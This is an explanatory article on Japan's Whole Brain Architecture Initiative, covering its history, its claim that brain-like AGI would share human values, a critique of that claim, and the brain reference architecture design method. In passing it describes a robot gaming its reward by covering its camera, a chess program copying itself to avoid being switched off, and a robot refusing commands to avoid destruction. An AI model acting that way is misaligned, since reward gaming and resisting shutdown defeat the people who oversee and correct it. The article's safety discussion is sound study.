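# Brain-based AGI design as a safety argument in Japan's Whole Brain Architecture Initiative

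## The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative and the ideas it started from

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative is a Japanese non-profit organisation that promotes the open development of human-like artificial intelligence modelled on the brain's architecture. A group of AI researchers founded it in August 2015, with Hiroshi Yamakawa as chair. Arakawa and Yamakawa write in *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* that its purpose is to support research toward AI with human-like cognitive abilities by studying the brain's entire architecture. Most of its work is organising seminars, programming events, shared software and shared design data.

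The Initiative's leaders have also argued that the design is safe. They expect an AI with a brain-like structure to share human values more readily than one with another design, and they expect open development to prevent any one party from owning it. Much work on AI safety takes a system's design as given and looks for ways to train, test or monitor it, whereas the Initiative's leaders proposed choosing the design partly for safety.

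### General intelligence, alignment and reward

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can handle the wide range of problems people can, including ones its designers did not foresee. A chess program or a medical diagnosis system, by contrast, is narrow. *汎用人工知能の研究動向* (Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise, 2014), a survey of the field for Japan's AI society, distinguishes the two by how a system gets its skills. An AGI can acquire many different skills, while a narrow system is designed for one task.

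An AGI in Yamakawa's sense would not only do many tasks but also carry knowledge from one to the next. Suppose engineers instead train one network to play chess and another to drive, then add a switch that sends each task to the matching network. Yamakawa's lecture slides, *全脳アーキテクチャ・アプローチ* ("The Whole Brain Architecture Approach"), call this "big switch" AI. It improves at each task with practice, but nothing it learns about driving helps it play chess, and it can't do a task that none of its networks was trained for. The slides illustrate the need for shared knowledge with a stranded robot vacuum cleaner, which lacks the everyday physical common sense to get out of a situation nobody planned for.

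Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want or value. This is harder for a general system, because its designers cannot check in advance how it will behave in situations they have not imagined. In *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity"), Yamakawa (2024) connects alignment research with existential risk, which here means the danger that people lose control of systems more intelligent than themselves and humanity does not survive.

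Many alignment problems stem from the reward function, the part of a learning system that scores outcomes as good or bad and so shapes what the system learns to pursue. Reward functions are used in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning that works by trial and error. As Arakawa and colleagues explain it, the learner assigns a value to each state it can recognise and picks actions that lead to states of higher value. It may not receive a score at every step. If r1, r2, r3 and so on are the scores at successive steps, the learner looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that maximises the expected total r1 + r2 + r3 + … (later scores usually count for somewhat less). This total doesn't account for what the designers intended, so a cleaning robot that loses points for dirt its camera detects can score as well by covering the camera as by cleaning the floor.

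In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, Yamakawa recalled that he took up reinforcement learning around 1990 because he wanted to know how people form their own sense of values (*Full Transcript*, 2017). His doctoral thesis was on intelligent systems that learn by reinforcement. When the institute asked him about AI safety, he said that work on it was not at all premature.

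### Three ways of using the brain

Whole brain emulation, the most literal way to use a brain, means copying a particular brain into software in enough detail that the copy behaves as the original would. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom edited a roadmap for it at Oxford University in 2008, and a group at Carboncopies is now updating the roadmap. In principle, the people making the copy don't need to understand how the brain thinks, provided they can measure it well enough.

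In *The whole brain architecture approach*, the Initiative's chair, Yamakawa (2021), accepts that a complete physical description of the brain would very likely reproduce human-like intelligence. His objection is that researchers cannot yet observe the activity of a whole brain at high enough resolution in space and time. Even with a full recording, they would struggle to connect the brain's complicated biological processes with their functions.

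A second option is to borrow the brain's principles of learning and organisation without copying any individual brain. The result is usually called brain-like AGI, or sometimes "neuromorphic AGI". One much-discussed candidate for such a principle is the uniformity of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Its areas do very different jobs with nearly the same circuitry, so many researchers hope that working out what that circuitry computes will provide a shortcut to AGI, as Arakawa and colleagues report. Projects vary widely in how much they borrow. Hierarchical Temporal Memory started mainly from the neocortex and its learning mechanism, while the AI company DeepMind, in Yamakawa's description, drew on the brain at a fairly high level of abstraction.

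The Initiative's form of brain-like AGI borrows mainly the brain's wiring. In discussions during 2014 and 2015, the founders defined the approach as building an AGI that resembles human intelligence, using the way the whole brain is organised as the model. A developer builds a software module for each of the brain's main organs, such as the neocortex, hippocampus, basal ganglia and amygdala. Each module does roughly the same job as its organ, and the modules are connected in the way the organs are. Some of the modules already existed in part. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) could partly explain the functions of about half the neocortex, that reinforcement learning corresponded to the basal ganglia, and that models of the cerebellum as a perceptron, a simple early neural network, were making progress. He called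 the brain a "coarse reference" for the work and said that the goal did not include understanding all its intricacies.

Although the parts come from machine learning, Yamakawa argues for using the brain as a guide to combining them. Engineers can combine learning modules in an enormous number of ways, and they have no theory for predicting which combination yields general intelligence. The brain is one arrangement that works, so staying close to it reduces the number of designs they have to explore. Engineers have often borrowed single components from living things, and Yamakawa's slides mention water-repellent surfaces modelled on the lotus leaf and image-recognition networks modelled on the visual system. Borrowing an organism's overall plan of integration is unusual, and the slides' entry for it reads "no actual examples?"

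The Initiative bases its work on what it calls its central hypothesis, which has two parts. The first is that the brain achieves its functions by combining machine-learning devices, each with a well-defined function, in a certain way. The second is that people can build a general intelligence of human level or above by combining artificial devices in imitation of the brain. The first part would be false if the brain's functions did not divide along anatomical lines. This was still unsettled in 2021, when Yamakawa wrote that researchers had described the operating principles of only a few regions. The second part could be false even if the first were true, because a coarse plan may leave out something that matters. The policy in the slides for that case was to start with the coarsest possible model and add detail as needed. By 2021, Yamakawa judged a plan at the level of whole organs too weak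 to recreate the brain's cognitive functions, and the Initiative had moved to brain reference architectures, which are standard design documents that pair a map of finer circuits with hypotheses about what each circuit computes.

The three routes offer different grounds for trust. An accurate emulation of a kind person should inherit that person's kindness. A machine that shares only the brain's layout inherits no one's character, so its values will depend on its reward function and what it learns.

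### From a seminar to a non-profit

Interest in AGI was reviving when the Japanese group formed. Most AI researchers had long since turned to narrow systems, but a collection of papers on AGI appeared in 2006, and an annual international conference began in 2008. In Japan, a small circle met to read the 2006 collection. Yuuji Ichisugi, Yutaka Matsuo and Yamakawa started the whole brain architecture seminars in the autumn of 2013. Ichisugi, of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, had begun to work out the technical idea with colleagues. They would interpret each organ of the brain as the simplest machine-learning device that fits, then integrate the devices. Matsuo was an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. Yamakawa had trained in physics before his doctorate and had worked at Fujitsu's laboratories since 1992.

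They held the first open seminar on 19 December 2013 to bring together people from AI, neuroscience and cognitive science. Yamakawa counts sixteen seminars up to October 2016, with about 200 people at each.

Deep learning had much to do with the initiative's timing. Yamakawa distinguishes an "adult" kind of AI, which reasons with rules that programmers can write down, from a "child" kind, which recognises objects and moves them, as infants learn to do without being able to explain how. Programmers had been building the adult kind for decades but made little progress on the child kind until neural networks could learn these skills from large amounts of data. Yamakawa thought the remaining problem was how to combine the two. Neuroscientists were also publishing connectomes, which are maps of the connections in a brain, including one of the mouse brain in 2014. These maps offered a possible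 plan for combining the two kinds of AI.

Funding came from Dwango, an internet company best known for the video site Nico Nico Douga. Dwango had been staging matches between professional players of shogi (Japanese chess) and computer programs, and its chairman, Kawakami, saw that the professionals were finding it harder to win. He took part in one of the seminars in 2014. Yamakawa then received an offer, and the Dwango Artificial Intelligence Laboratory opened that October as a long-term investment that was not expected to make an immediate profit. Yamakawa directed it until March 2019, according to a biographical note he wrote. He is now a principal researcher at the University of Tokyo and a director of the AI Alignment Network, alongside his post at the Initiative.

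The non-profit followed in August 2015. The Dwango laboratory developed technology itself, while the Initiative promoted development by others, because Yamakawa thought that private control of the approach might defeat its public purpose. Matsuo and Koichi Takahashi, who had both taken part in Japan's early debates on AI and society, became vice-chairs. Matsuo headed the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, and Takahashi took part in discussion groups on the ethics, economics and law of AI. Under the society's guidelines, future AI should itself follow the ethical principles that bind AI researchers. Naoya Arakawa, a freelance researcher when he wrote the 2014 survey with Yamakawa and Ryutaro Ichise, joined the Initiative and co-wrote its English-language introduction.

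In 2017, Yamakawa gave the Initiative's vision as "to create a world in which AI exists in harmony with humanity". Its mission is "to promote the open development of whole brain architecture", with the further aim of making human-friendly AGI "a public good for all of mankind". Its three values are Study ("deepen and spread our expertise"), Imagine ("broaden our views through public dialogue"), and Build ("create AGI through open collaboration"). The Initiative's official goal was to create AGI by around 2030, an average of the estimates of people involved. Yamakawa's own estimate, in an expert survey some years earlier, had been 2023.

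### What the Initiative does

In its first years the Initiative mainly brought engineers together and gave them tools. It ran the seminars every other month, held hackathons in September 2015 and October 2016, and maintained an online community that also met in person every two weeks. The slides give a target of 10,000 engineers. Volunteers worked on Life in Silico, a virtual world built with a free game engine, in which an AI agent learns by acting. The slides describe it as a simulator for the thousand days it takes an AI to grow to the age of three. Another platform, BriCA, lets developers connect separate learning modules and run them as one system.

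The effort later shifted from tools to brain reference architectures. In September 2021, Yamakawa announced a standard data format for these architectures and a method for using it in a University of Tokyo press release, *脳を参考としてヒトのような汎用人工知能を開発する方法論を標準化* (2021) ("Standardising a methodology for developing human-like AGI with reference to the brain"). The Initiative then began a series of international workshops on this data. Yamakawa (2024) announced the first for 16 July 2024, a free online evening event with a keynote by the neuroscientist Kenji Doya and a tutorial on constructing the data.

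The group remained active through 2025. In May, Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025), including Arakawa, were on the programme of a session that Yamakawa co-organised at Japan's AI society. The third international workshop took place on 24 November at the International Conference on Neural Information Processing (ICONIP). ICONIP 2025's *2025 ICONIP Workshop* (2025) lists it as a three-hour event under Yoshimasa Tawatsuji and Yamakawa, and the conference timetable (ICONIP 2025, 2025) also includes a tutorial on designing brain-like AI software. At the workshop, Taniguchi (2025), in *[ICONIP2025 Workshop] From Whole-Brain Architecture to General-Purpose Intelligent Robots*, presented a brain-based model meant to run on robots. Yamakawa, Taniguchi and Nakashima (2025), in *[CFP] Invitation to Submit*, called for papers for a special session at the same conference titled "Toward Safe Brain-Inspired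 AI".

The Initiative's most recent activity is its yearly prize for work on brain-inspired AGI. Yamakawa (2026), in *[Deadline Extended] WBAI Incentive Award 2026*, invited nominations until 31 May 2026 and planned the ceremony for the eleventh Whole Brain Architecture Symposium, in the summer or autumn. The 2025 prizes went to Meysam Hashemi, for work on computer models of individual patients' brains, and to Aran Nayebi, for reverse-engineering natural intelligence with embodied agents.

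The winner receives a certificate and 50,000 yen, a few hundred US dollars. Yamakawa and colleagues (2022) opened a crowdfunding page for monthly donations that October and posted progress reports on it into 2025. The page shows no supporters, and in September 2024 Yamakawa skipped a monthly report for that reason.

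## The safety argument in the Initiative's own words

Yamakawa made most of the Initiative's safety argument in slides and interviews, a few sentences at a time. The fullest statements date from January to April 2017.

### Affinity and openness

In a remote lecture for Kobe University, dated 17 January 2017, Yamakawa explained what a brain-like AI could contribute to the Initiative's vision of AI in harmony with humanity. One property he listed in his slides is "high affinity with human intelligence", with the note "including value system". The Japanese word for affinity, *shinwasei*, can mean compatibility or getting along well, so the claim covers more than shared values. Yamakawa's stated aim was to make the earliest AGI kind to everyone.

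On the same slide, Yamakawa cited six of the eight principles for AI research and development that a Japanese government study group proposed in 2016: transparency, user support, controllability, safety, ethics and accountability. He left out security and privacy, which have no obvious connection to whether an AI resembles the brain. The study group defined transparency strictly, as people's ability to explain and verify how a system operates.

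For a panel in March 2017, Yamakawa linked "high affinity with human intelligence" to transparency, controllability, accountability and value alignment. He linked open co-creation, or development that outsiders can join, to the common good and race avoidance. Value alignment, common good and race avoidance are headings in the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines from a Future of Life Institute conference in California in January 2017. Under the race avoidance principle, developers should cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety. Matsuo, one of the Initiative's vice-chairs, attended the conference.

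In an interview with the Future of Life Institute on 5 April, Yamakawa went beyond citing a principle and gave some reasons why a brain-based design might satisfy it. He divided the merits of the approach into two kinds, the first being affinity with humans. He thought that building an AI to resemble the brain would make it easier to give it "the same behavior and sense of values as humans". He also thought people would find it comparatively easy to communicate with an AI "designed to think like a human", even if it later became more intelligent than they are. He gave the example of an AI that looks after children, which has to understand how a child feels. He said this seemed equivalent to value alignment as the institute discussed it.

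Yamakawa's childcare example shows only why a machine might need a human-like grasp of emotion, not what would make it care about the child. A good nursery worker understands a child's feelings and also wants the child to be well, but a confidence trickster may have the same understanding and quite different aims.

The second merit was that everyone could share the finished AGI. As neuroscientists map the whole brain, developers can build a software platform with the same structure and contribute parts to it. Yamakawa expected a medium-scale map of a human or rodent brain to correspond to a design diagram with hundreds of machine-learning modules. With many contributors, he said, the result would be unlikely to become "someone's" project.

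Most English-speaking readers probably know a shorter version of this interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). It keeps the sentences on shared values and easier communication, but the editors cut the childcare example, the comparison with value alignment and Yamakawa's explanation of how a brain-based platform would make AGI a shared possession. Openness appears there mainly in the Initiative's mission statement.

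Later statements were looser. Yamakawa's slides for the Beneficial AGI conference in January 2019 put the case in terms of a "basis of trust building". This is a more modest idea than shared values, since people can build trust with someone whose values differ from their own. Yamakawa's 2024 essay develops the idea further, proposing brain-like AGI as a bridge between people and superintelligence. A month after the conference, he lectured at the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences in Sofia. His summary of the lecture in *The Future of AI* describes the Initiative's approach but does not present brain-likeness as a safeguard. He argued there that developers and everyone else with a stake in an advanced AGI would have to work together from a very early stage to keep control of it.

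In slides from October 2019, Arakawa presented the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative and described its vision as "being Beneficial". He conceded that some humans are bad but suggested that simulating people might help researchers understand and control such badness in AI. He concluded only that "hopefully the approach will be socially beneficial".

### What the founders argued before 2017

The founders had discussed the dangers of AGI for years by then, but their earlier remedies were different. In *Feasibility of the Artificial General Intelligence*, Ichisugi (2014) expected an artificial brain to behave much like a natural one and thought this might have practical benefits. Such a machine might easily learn to use tools made for people, and its teachers might be able to reuse school curricula and textbooks.

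Ichisugi relied on engineering and law for safety. He borrowed the idea of inherent safety, which means reducing the source of a hazard itself, for example by giving a machine less kinetic energy. He concluded that a robot on the market should have no more capacity to move, learn and reason than its job requires. He also wanted governments to regulate the development, manufacture and possession of highly intelligent robots as potentially dangerous goods and weapons.

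Yamakawa discussed the subject in *When artificial intelligence surpasses humanity, what will happen?*, a Dentsu-ho interview first published in Japanese on August 17, 2015, the month the Initiative was founded. He cited the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's warning about giving a machine a simple goal. A program told only to win at chess might copy itself across the internet, because it can't keep accumulating knowledge once someone switches it off. As a remedy, Yamakawa cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's call for careful design of an AI's values and for ways of containing it. Yamakawa said people should work out how to control AI before it overtakes them.

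In 2015 Yamakawa also said that an advanced AI should have two top-level goals, the happiness of all and the survival of humanity, and should balance them where they conflict. He thought diversity helps a species to survive but can be hard on individuals, so a uniform population might be happier but would be more likely to die out. Designers would choose these goals for the AI, and few people, if any, organise their own lives around them. By contrast, in 2017 he proposed that an AI could have the same sense of values as people because it was built like them.

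In the interview, Yamakawa also warned about relying on resemblance to the brain. He said that the first human-level AGI should be similar to a human brain if the whole brain architecture approach succeeded, but that the similarity would not necessarily last once AI began designing its own successors.

Documents from 2016 also omit the safety claim. In an October article in the journal of Japan's Information Processing Society, Yamakawa (2016) named two benefits of referring to the brain when building AGI: it offers hints for design, and it helps many people develop a system together. As its title indicates, *Whole Brain Architecture Approach Is a Feasible Way* (Yamakawa, Osawa and Matsuo, 2016) argued that the approach could work. The announcement of the Initiative's hackathon that October, which survives in part on the bookmarking site Hatena, gave high autonomy as one reason to learn from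 the brain. The organisers used "autonomy" to mean an unbroken cycle of perceiving a situation, deciding and acting. Autonomy makes a machine more useful, but many safety researchers would consider it a concern.

The idea that AGI should be public dates from 2015, the year the Initiative was founded. In July of that year, Yamakawa sketched a future society of augmented humans and "various public AIs", with the wealth they produce going to everyone. In the hackathon announcement, Japan's AI society supported open AGI development on the grounds that disclosing the technology would help people find ways for fast-moving AI to advance alongside humanity. The claim that a brain-like AGI would more easily share human values first appears in the January 2017 lecture, about seventeen months after the founding. Yamakawa may have made the claim aloud before then, but the dated sources don't support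 calling it one of the reasons for founding the Initiative.

### The argument as four premises

Yamakawa never set the argument out step by step. Put together from his statements, it runs as follows:

1. An AGI whose design comes from the brain will think in a human-like way.
2. Developers can instil human values more easily in an AGI that thinks in a human-like way.
3. People can more easily communicate with such an AGI, understand it and predict what it will do.
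4. An open design based on the brain can belong to everyone.

The Initiative's central hypothesis is about ability, so it is not enough to support Premise 1. A machine could match people at every task while reaching its answers in quite different ways. Human-like thinking probably also depends on a human-like upbringing, as Yamakawa accepted in the 2017 interview. The Dwango laboratory was studying how children come to understand the physical world because he thought an AI would not grow up as a human does unless it acquired its knowledge as a child does. Ichisugi similarly expected a robot with an artificial brain to learn common sense if it grew up where people do, starting with facts such as that colliding objects make a noise and learning more abstract ones through life in society.

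Even then, an artificial brain would only partly resemble a human one. Ichisugi pointed out that only cost would limit its memory and speed of thought, that it would have no natural lifespan, and that it could easily copy or alter itself. He called these last features a source of serious danger. People have little experience of a mind that thinks as they do but can make a thousand copies of itself, so their knowledge of human behaviour may be a poor guide to what it would do.

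Premise 2 depends on where the system's values come from. Yamakawa's note "including value system" suggests that a brain-like AGI would have something corresponding to the parts of the brain that make people want things. Ichisugi advised against copying them. He argued that human emotions and drives evolved to ensure that people leave descendants, so engineers should design new ones that serve people. For example, they might make a robot feel pleasure when it does its assigned task well. They might also make it dislike physical shocks so that it avoids breaking itself, but keep its urge to preserve itself weaker than its urge to help.

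These are two different safety cases. If developers copy human drives, they have to accept the bad ones or find a way to remove them. If they design the drives themselves, the system's values are only as good as that design, and its human-like reasoning guarantees nothing about its aims. A position between the two is that a brain-like system learns its values from people, and learns them readily because it forms similar concepts. An ethicist told Yamakawa at a conference that human morality contains contradictions and is therefore hard to write down logically. If that is right, a machine that can learn morality from examples has an advantage over one that needs a written rule, though it would still need some reason to act on what it learned.

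The term "human values" also needs a more precise definition. Yamakawa observed in the interview that people tend to put their own country before humanity. An AI that reproduced this tendency would have human values but would still protect everyone's interests poorly.

Premise 3 combines three abilities that don't always go together. Yamakawa explicitly claimed that communication would be easier, which requires people and the AGI to share enough concepts to understand each other's words and intentions. Understanding in the study group's sense is much harder to achieve, because people must be able to explain and verify how the system operates. In the interview, Yamakawa described working out what a deep learning network has learned as an important technical hurdle. A brain-like system made of such networks would have a familiar overall plan, but each module might remain obscure. He also said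 that developers could break the design down into functional parts. He offered this as an aid to engineering, but it could also help with inspection, and he later tried to use it that way in his proposal for brain-based interpretability.

The idea that a brain-like AGI would be predictable comes mostly from readers. It does not appear in the January 2017 slide, the interview, or Yamakawa's 2021 paper on the method. Being able to follow an AGI's reasoning would not guarantee being able to predict its decisions, just as someone can understand a friend's decision afterwards without having expected it. The inference is still natural, since people often predict one another by imagining what they would do themselves.

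On one slide in the January lecture, Yamakawa illustrated autonomy with a robot whose behaviour is not fully predictable. It may refuse a command in order to avoid being destroyed, and it may make judgements nobody expected. In the interview, he recalled suggesting a network kill switch at a government forum in March 2017 to limit the autonomy of cloud-based AI. He evidently did not think that resemblance to the brain would be enough to keep every AI under control.

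Premise 4 is largely independent of the others. Developers could publish the design of an AGI that has nothing to do with the brain, and a company could build a brain-like one in secret. The brain adds a plan that no one owns and that researchers with different theories can all accept as a reference. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that earlier efforts to combine many researchers' work on a single architecture had become increasingly difficult. In the October 2016 article, he explained that if everyone on a team agrees to prefer the version closer to the brain, their separate efforts are less likely to diverge, and the team is less likely to discover late that the parts don't fit.

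A common plan makes joint development easier, but people outside the leading laboratories would still need computing power and data to use a published design. Wide access must also be no more dangerous than monopoly, and Yamakawa named the growing number of decision-makers able to destroy humanity as the greatest risk from AGI.

### Safety and speed

Yamakawa spent more time on how quickly the approach could produce AGI than on how safe the result would be. In the 2017 interview, he listed four merits of efficiency after the two merits of affinity and sharing. Many people can work on the system at once. The brain shows how to divide general intelligence into parts, which engineers can't do by their usual method of starting from one specific goal. Developers can sketch the whole before the parts are ready, as Benz's three-wheeled motor car of 1886 gave later carmakers a framework to improve.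 Finally, some of the parts already exist. A slide in the January lecture presents the approach as a candidate for the fastest route to AGI.

The emphasis on speed is even stronger in the 2021 paper, whose subtitle begins with "Accelerating". Its case for brain-based design is that it shortens the search for a design, and neither the introduction nor the conclusions contain a safety argument. In a short passage on applications, Yamakawa writes that the greatest use of such systems would be to build AI that has "familiarity with humans" when communicating with them. He adds that knowledge of human cognitive impairments might help with "problematic behavior" in brain-inspired AI. The University of Tokyo's press release that September also listed psychiatry and human-agent interaction among the fields that could benefit, and its summary of the main points doesn't mention safety.

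The methodology paper does not mention safety, but such papers naturally concentrate on method, so the omission does not mean that Yamakawa had dropped the idea. He also never ranked the two aims. Still, the engineering case takes up far more of the written record and is more detailed, and an engineer could accept all of it without caring about safety.

Speed is part of the safety argument because Yamakawa wanted the *earliest* AGI to be friendly and publicly owned, so a brain-like design has to be finished before its rivals. A slower approach could be safe and still fail on this reasoning, because someone else's AGI would already be in use. But moving faster also leaves less time for the work on control that he had called for in 2015. In one of the January slides, he raises the possibility that, with open development on a brain-like architecture, people might suddenly notice that AGI was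 already complete. He may have meant this hopefully, since he had told Dentsu-ho that he wanted a gentle transition that people would notice only once it was over, but noticing so late would leave little opportunity to test the system first.

Yamakawa also expected the human-level stage to be short. Ray Kurzweil had predicted sixteen years between an AI equal to one person and an AI equal to all of humanity combined. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that this transition might take a few days or a few months, because a human-level AGI could take over AI research and run many copies of itself around the clock. If its successors need not resemble the brain, as he had said in 2015, any safety benefit from that resemblance would be brief. The first system would have to pass its values on to the systems it designs, and Yamakawa did not explain how.

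## How a brain reference architecture is made and used

The safety argument assumes that an AGI will think in a human-like way if its design comes from the brain. How human-like its thinking can be depends on how much of the brain the designers copy and how they fill the gaps in what neuroscientists know. Yamakawa described a procedure for both in 2021, and the Initiative has since turned it into manuals for outside contributors.

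The original plan of one module per brain organ gave engineers no way to get from neuroscience papers to working software. When the University of Tokyo announced the new method, it listed three obstacles that had become clear over the years. Few people know both neuroscience and software development, and it is hard to train more. There are too many findings about the whole brain for one person to base a design on. Someone also has to decide how finely to describe the brain before programmers can use the findings.

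Yamakawa dealt with the first two obstacles by dividing the work. People who know neuroscience write a brain reference architecture (BRA), and programmers use it as a specification. The anatomical half of a BRA is the brain information flow (BIF), a map of brain circuits and their connections. The functional half is the hypothetical component diagram (HCD), which assigns a supposed computation to each circuit. A programmer can work from the HCD alone, without a deep knowledge of the brain.

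### The level of detail

Yamakawa chose the level of detail that neuroscientists call mesoscopic, at which designers describe groups of neurons and the bundles of fibres connecting them. He considered whole organs too coarse a unit, but modelling the metabolism inside each neuron would complicate the design and need much more computing power.

The smallest group in a BIF is the uniform circuit, which consists of neurons of one type in one brain region. Yamakawa stopped at this level because, when the tip of one neuron's fibre touches another neuron, the receiving neuron identifies the sender's type biochemically. The receiver does not distinguish between neurons in the same uniform circuit, so it can treat their output as one kind of signal. The software equivalent is an argument, which is a value (often a list of numbers) that one part of a program passes to another. Researchers have found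 that the variables in some computational models of well-studied regions match uniform circuits.

Elsewhere in the brain, the match is an assumption, which the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023) calls a hypothesis. If neurons of one type in one region carried several unrelated messages, a single label for their output would be wrong, and so would the design of any component that relied on that label.

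### The map of circuits

A BIF is a directed graph, meaning a set of points joined by arrows. The points are circuits, which may overlap and can be as small as a uniform circuit or as large as the entire visual cortex. The arrows are connections, which are bundles of axons, the long fibres through which neurons send signals. A connection can end at a circuit of any size but must start from a uniform circuit, so that it carries only one kind of signal.

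Designers also record the animal species, the neurotransmitter, whether the signal excites or inhibits, and the papers that support each entry. Where they can, they add the number of neurons and axons. These counts help them work out functions, because the number of axons in a bundle limits how much information it can carry.

The map doesn't depend on any task. An animal's wiring is the same whether it is looking for food or running away, so teams working on different abilities can share one map. The Initiative maintains a common map called WholeBIF, which takes its region names from an atlas of the developing human brain made by the Allen Institute, an American research organisation.

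For WholeBIF, designers following the Initiative's guide use data from humans and other apes for the neocortex, and mainly rodent data for the regions beneath it. Yamakawa described such data as "chimeric". Rodent data is easier to work with. In mice, for example, researchers can estimate how many axons run from one region to another by multiplying the number of neurons in the first region by the share that project to the second, but nobody had comprehensive neuron counts for the human brain when Yamakawa wrote his paper.

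This mixture weakens the claim that the design is specifically human. The amygdala and basal ganglia, which are heavily involved in fear and reward, lie beneath the neocortex, so much of the wiring most closely tied to motivation comes from rodents. The difference from humans may be small, since researchers often suggest that these circuits play similar roles across species.

Designers also have to fill gaps in the known anatomy. They may need a connection between two small circuits when anatomists have reported only one between the larger regions that contain them. *BRA Data Preparation Manual* (Yamakawa, 2022) lets them enter the finer connection if they record how it relates to the one in the literature. If they need a uniform circuit that nobody has described, they can define a temporary one and mark its source as "makeshift". Readers can then see which parts of the data are guesses.

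### Dopamine as an error signal

The HCD adapts the component diagram, a standard way for software engineers to show which parts of a program depend on which others. Each component in an HCD corresponds to a circuit in the BIF, and each dependency corresponds to a connection. The diagram is hypothetical because the brain may not compute what the designer has written down.

Yamakawa illustrated the idea with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Many neuroscientists think they carry out actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which the learner has two parts. The critic estimates the value of the current situation, meaning how much reward to expect from there on, and the actor chooses what to do. After each action, the learner works out how far the result differed from the critic's estimate:

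δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the critic's value for the old situation, V(s′) is its value for the new one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the critic's value is 5 for the old situation and 6 for the new one, and the action brings a reward of 1. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, δ is 1 + 6 − 5 = 2, so the result was better than expected. The critic then raises its estimate for the old situation, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action. Engineers call δ the temporal difference error, or TD error.

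In Yamakawa's example, four uniform circuits in the BIF match four components in the HCD. One circuit is the matrix of the striatum, the tissue that makes up most of the basal ganglia's input area. Its component calculates the values of possible actions. Another is the substantia nigra pars compacta, a cluster of midbrain cells that release dopamine. Its component calculates the TD error, δ, and the dopamine pathway leading out of the cluster becomes the line in the diagram that carries δ to other components. A programmer can build a component that takes in rewards and value estimates and sends out δ without knowing what dopamine is. The diagram shows where the error signal goes, but the developer still has to decide what counts as a reward.

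The basal ganglia are a favourable case because neuroscientists had a well-developed theory of what the circuits compute before anyone drew the diagram. Neuroscientists have theories this developed for only a few regions, so Yamakawa needed a procedure for the others.

### The three steps of the SCID method

Neuroscientists usually identify a circuit's function by recording its activity and looking for something in the outside world that varies with it. This is how they found place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Yamakawa pointed out that the approach works best close to the senses and muscles, or for activity with an obvious correlate such as reward. In most of the brain, activity mixes many kinds of information and is hard to interpret. But anatomical data exist for nearly the whole brain, at least in rodents.

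Structure-constrained Interface Decomposition, the SCID method, therefore starts from the anatomy. In Yamakawa's paper it has three steps:

1. Designers choose a region and its top-level function, the overall job they think it does. At the same time they record its anatomy as a BIF and check that some arrangement of components could turn the region's inputs into its outputs.
2. They break the top-level function down into smaller functions and place these on the region's circuits, in as many ways as they can think of. Each way that fits the anatomy is a candidate HCD.
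3. They reject candidates that contradict findings from neuroscience, cognitive psychology, evolution or development.

A hypothetical example shows how anatomy narrows the choice. Suppose a region has four circuits and performs four functions, one per circuit. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the functions to the circuits. If one function needs input from the eyes and only one circuit receives any, that function's place is fixed and 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 arrangements remain. If the anatomy also fixes a second function, only 2 remain, and a finding from a psychology experiment might rule out one of them.

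The real task is harder than this because the designer doesn't start with the correct list of four functions. If the list is wrong, the procedure can still end with a single arrangement that fits the wiring perfectly. The Initiative's guide partly addresses this by advising designers to choose a fairly wide region, because many hypotheses fit a small region with simple wiring. A wider region has more connections that a hypothesis can conflict with.

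Designers don't have to settle on one HCD either. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative considers a comprehensive list of surviving candidates more important, because an HCD that works for one region may conflict with those for neighbouring regions when someone tries to join them. If a designer has only one HCD because they did not think of others, the work is unfinished according to the guide.

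Yamakawa also considered the objection that engineers may go wrong if they take the brain apart like a designed machine, since nobody designed it. He replied that natural selection often gives the brain's physical mechanisms a purpose, and that computational neuroscientists already rely on this when they write an algorithm for a brain function. This is a reasonable basis for looking for functions, but it gives less support to the idea that each function will have its own circuit, since evolution can use one circuit for several jobs.

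Designers often confuse what a circuit can do with what they want it to do. In the guide's example, two groups of neurons inhibit each other. The group with the stronger input silences the other, so the circuit switches between two outputs wherever it sits in the brain. The guide calls this switching a capability. "Choose between two actions" is a requirement, which comes from the designer's idea of the region's overall job. The circuit can meet that requirement only if its two inputs represent actions. Designers therefore record capabilities and requirements separately in a chart called a function realization graph, and explain why the capabilities support the requirements. Yamakawa's manual also provides for a language model to assess these explanations.

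### From diagram to software

Machine-learning components often behave somewhat differently from what their designers intended, and when several of them learn at once, the whole system quickly becomes much harder to control. Yamakawa's solution was stub-driven development, named after the programmer's word for a simple stand-in. Developers first build the complete system from components that follow fixed rules and don't learn. They then replace these one at a time with learning components, bringing the system's behaviour closer to what the HCD describes.

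Each program built this way performs only the task its HCD was written for. Two such programs side by side would amount to "big switch" AI, with no knowledge shared between them, so Yamakawa planned to combine them through merge development. Suppose one program uses components A, C, D and E, and another uses B, C, D and F. Without a shared map, two teams might build C and D so differently that nobody would recognise them as the same components. The BIF lets the teams match their versions of each component to the same brain circuit. They can then keep whichever version is closer to the brain, or write a new one that combines the strengths of both.

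*A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (Tadahiro Taniguchi, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2021) proposes a more mathematical way of joining the parts. It extends BRA-driven development with a step that turns the anatomy into a probabilistic generative model, which describes how hidden causes produce what a system observes. For example, a robot's position determines what its camera sees, and the system can work backwards from the picture to infer that position.

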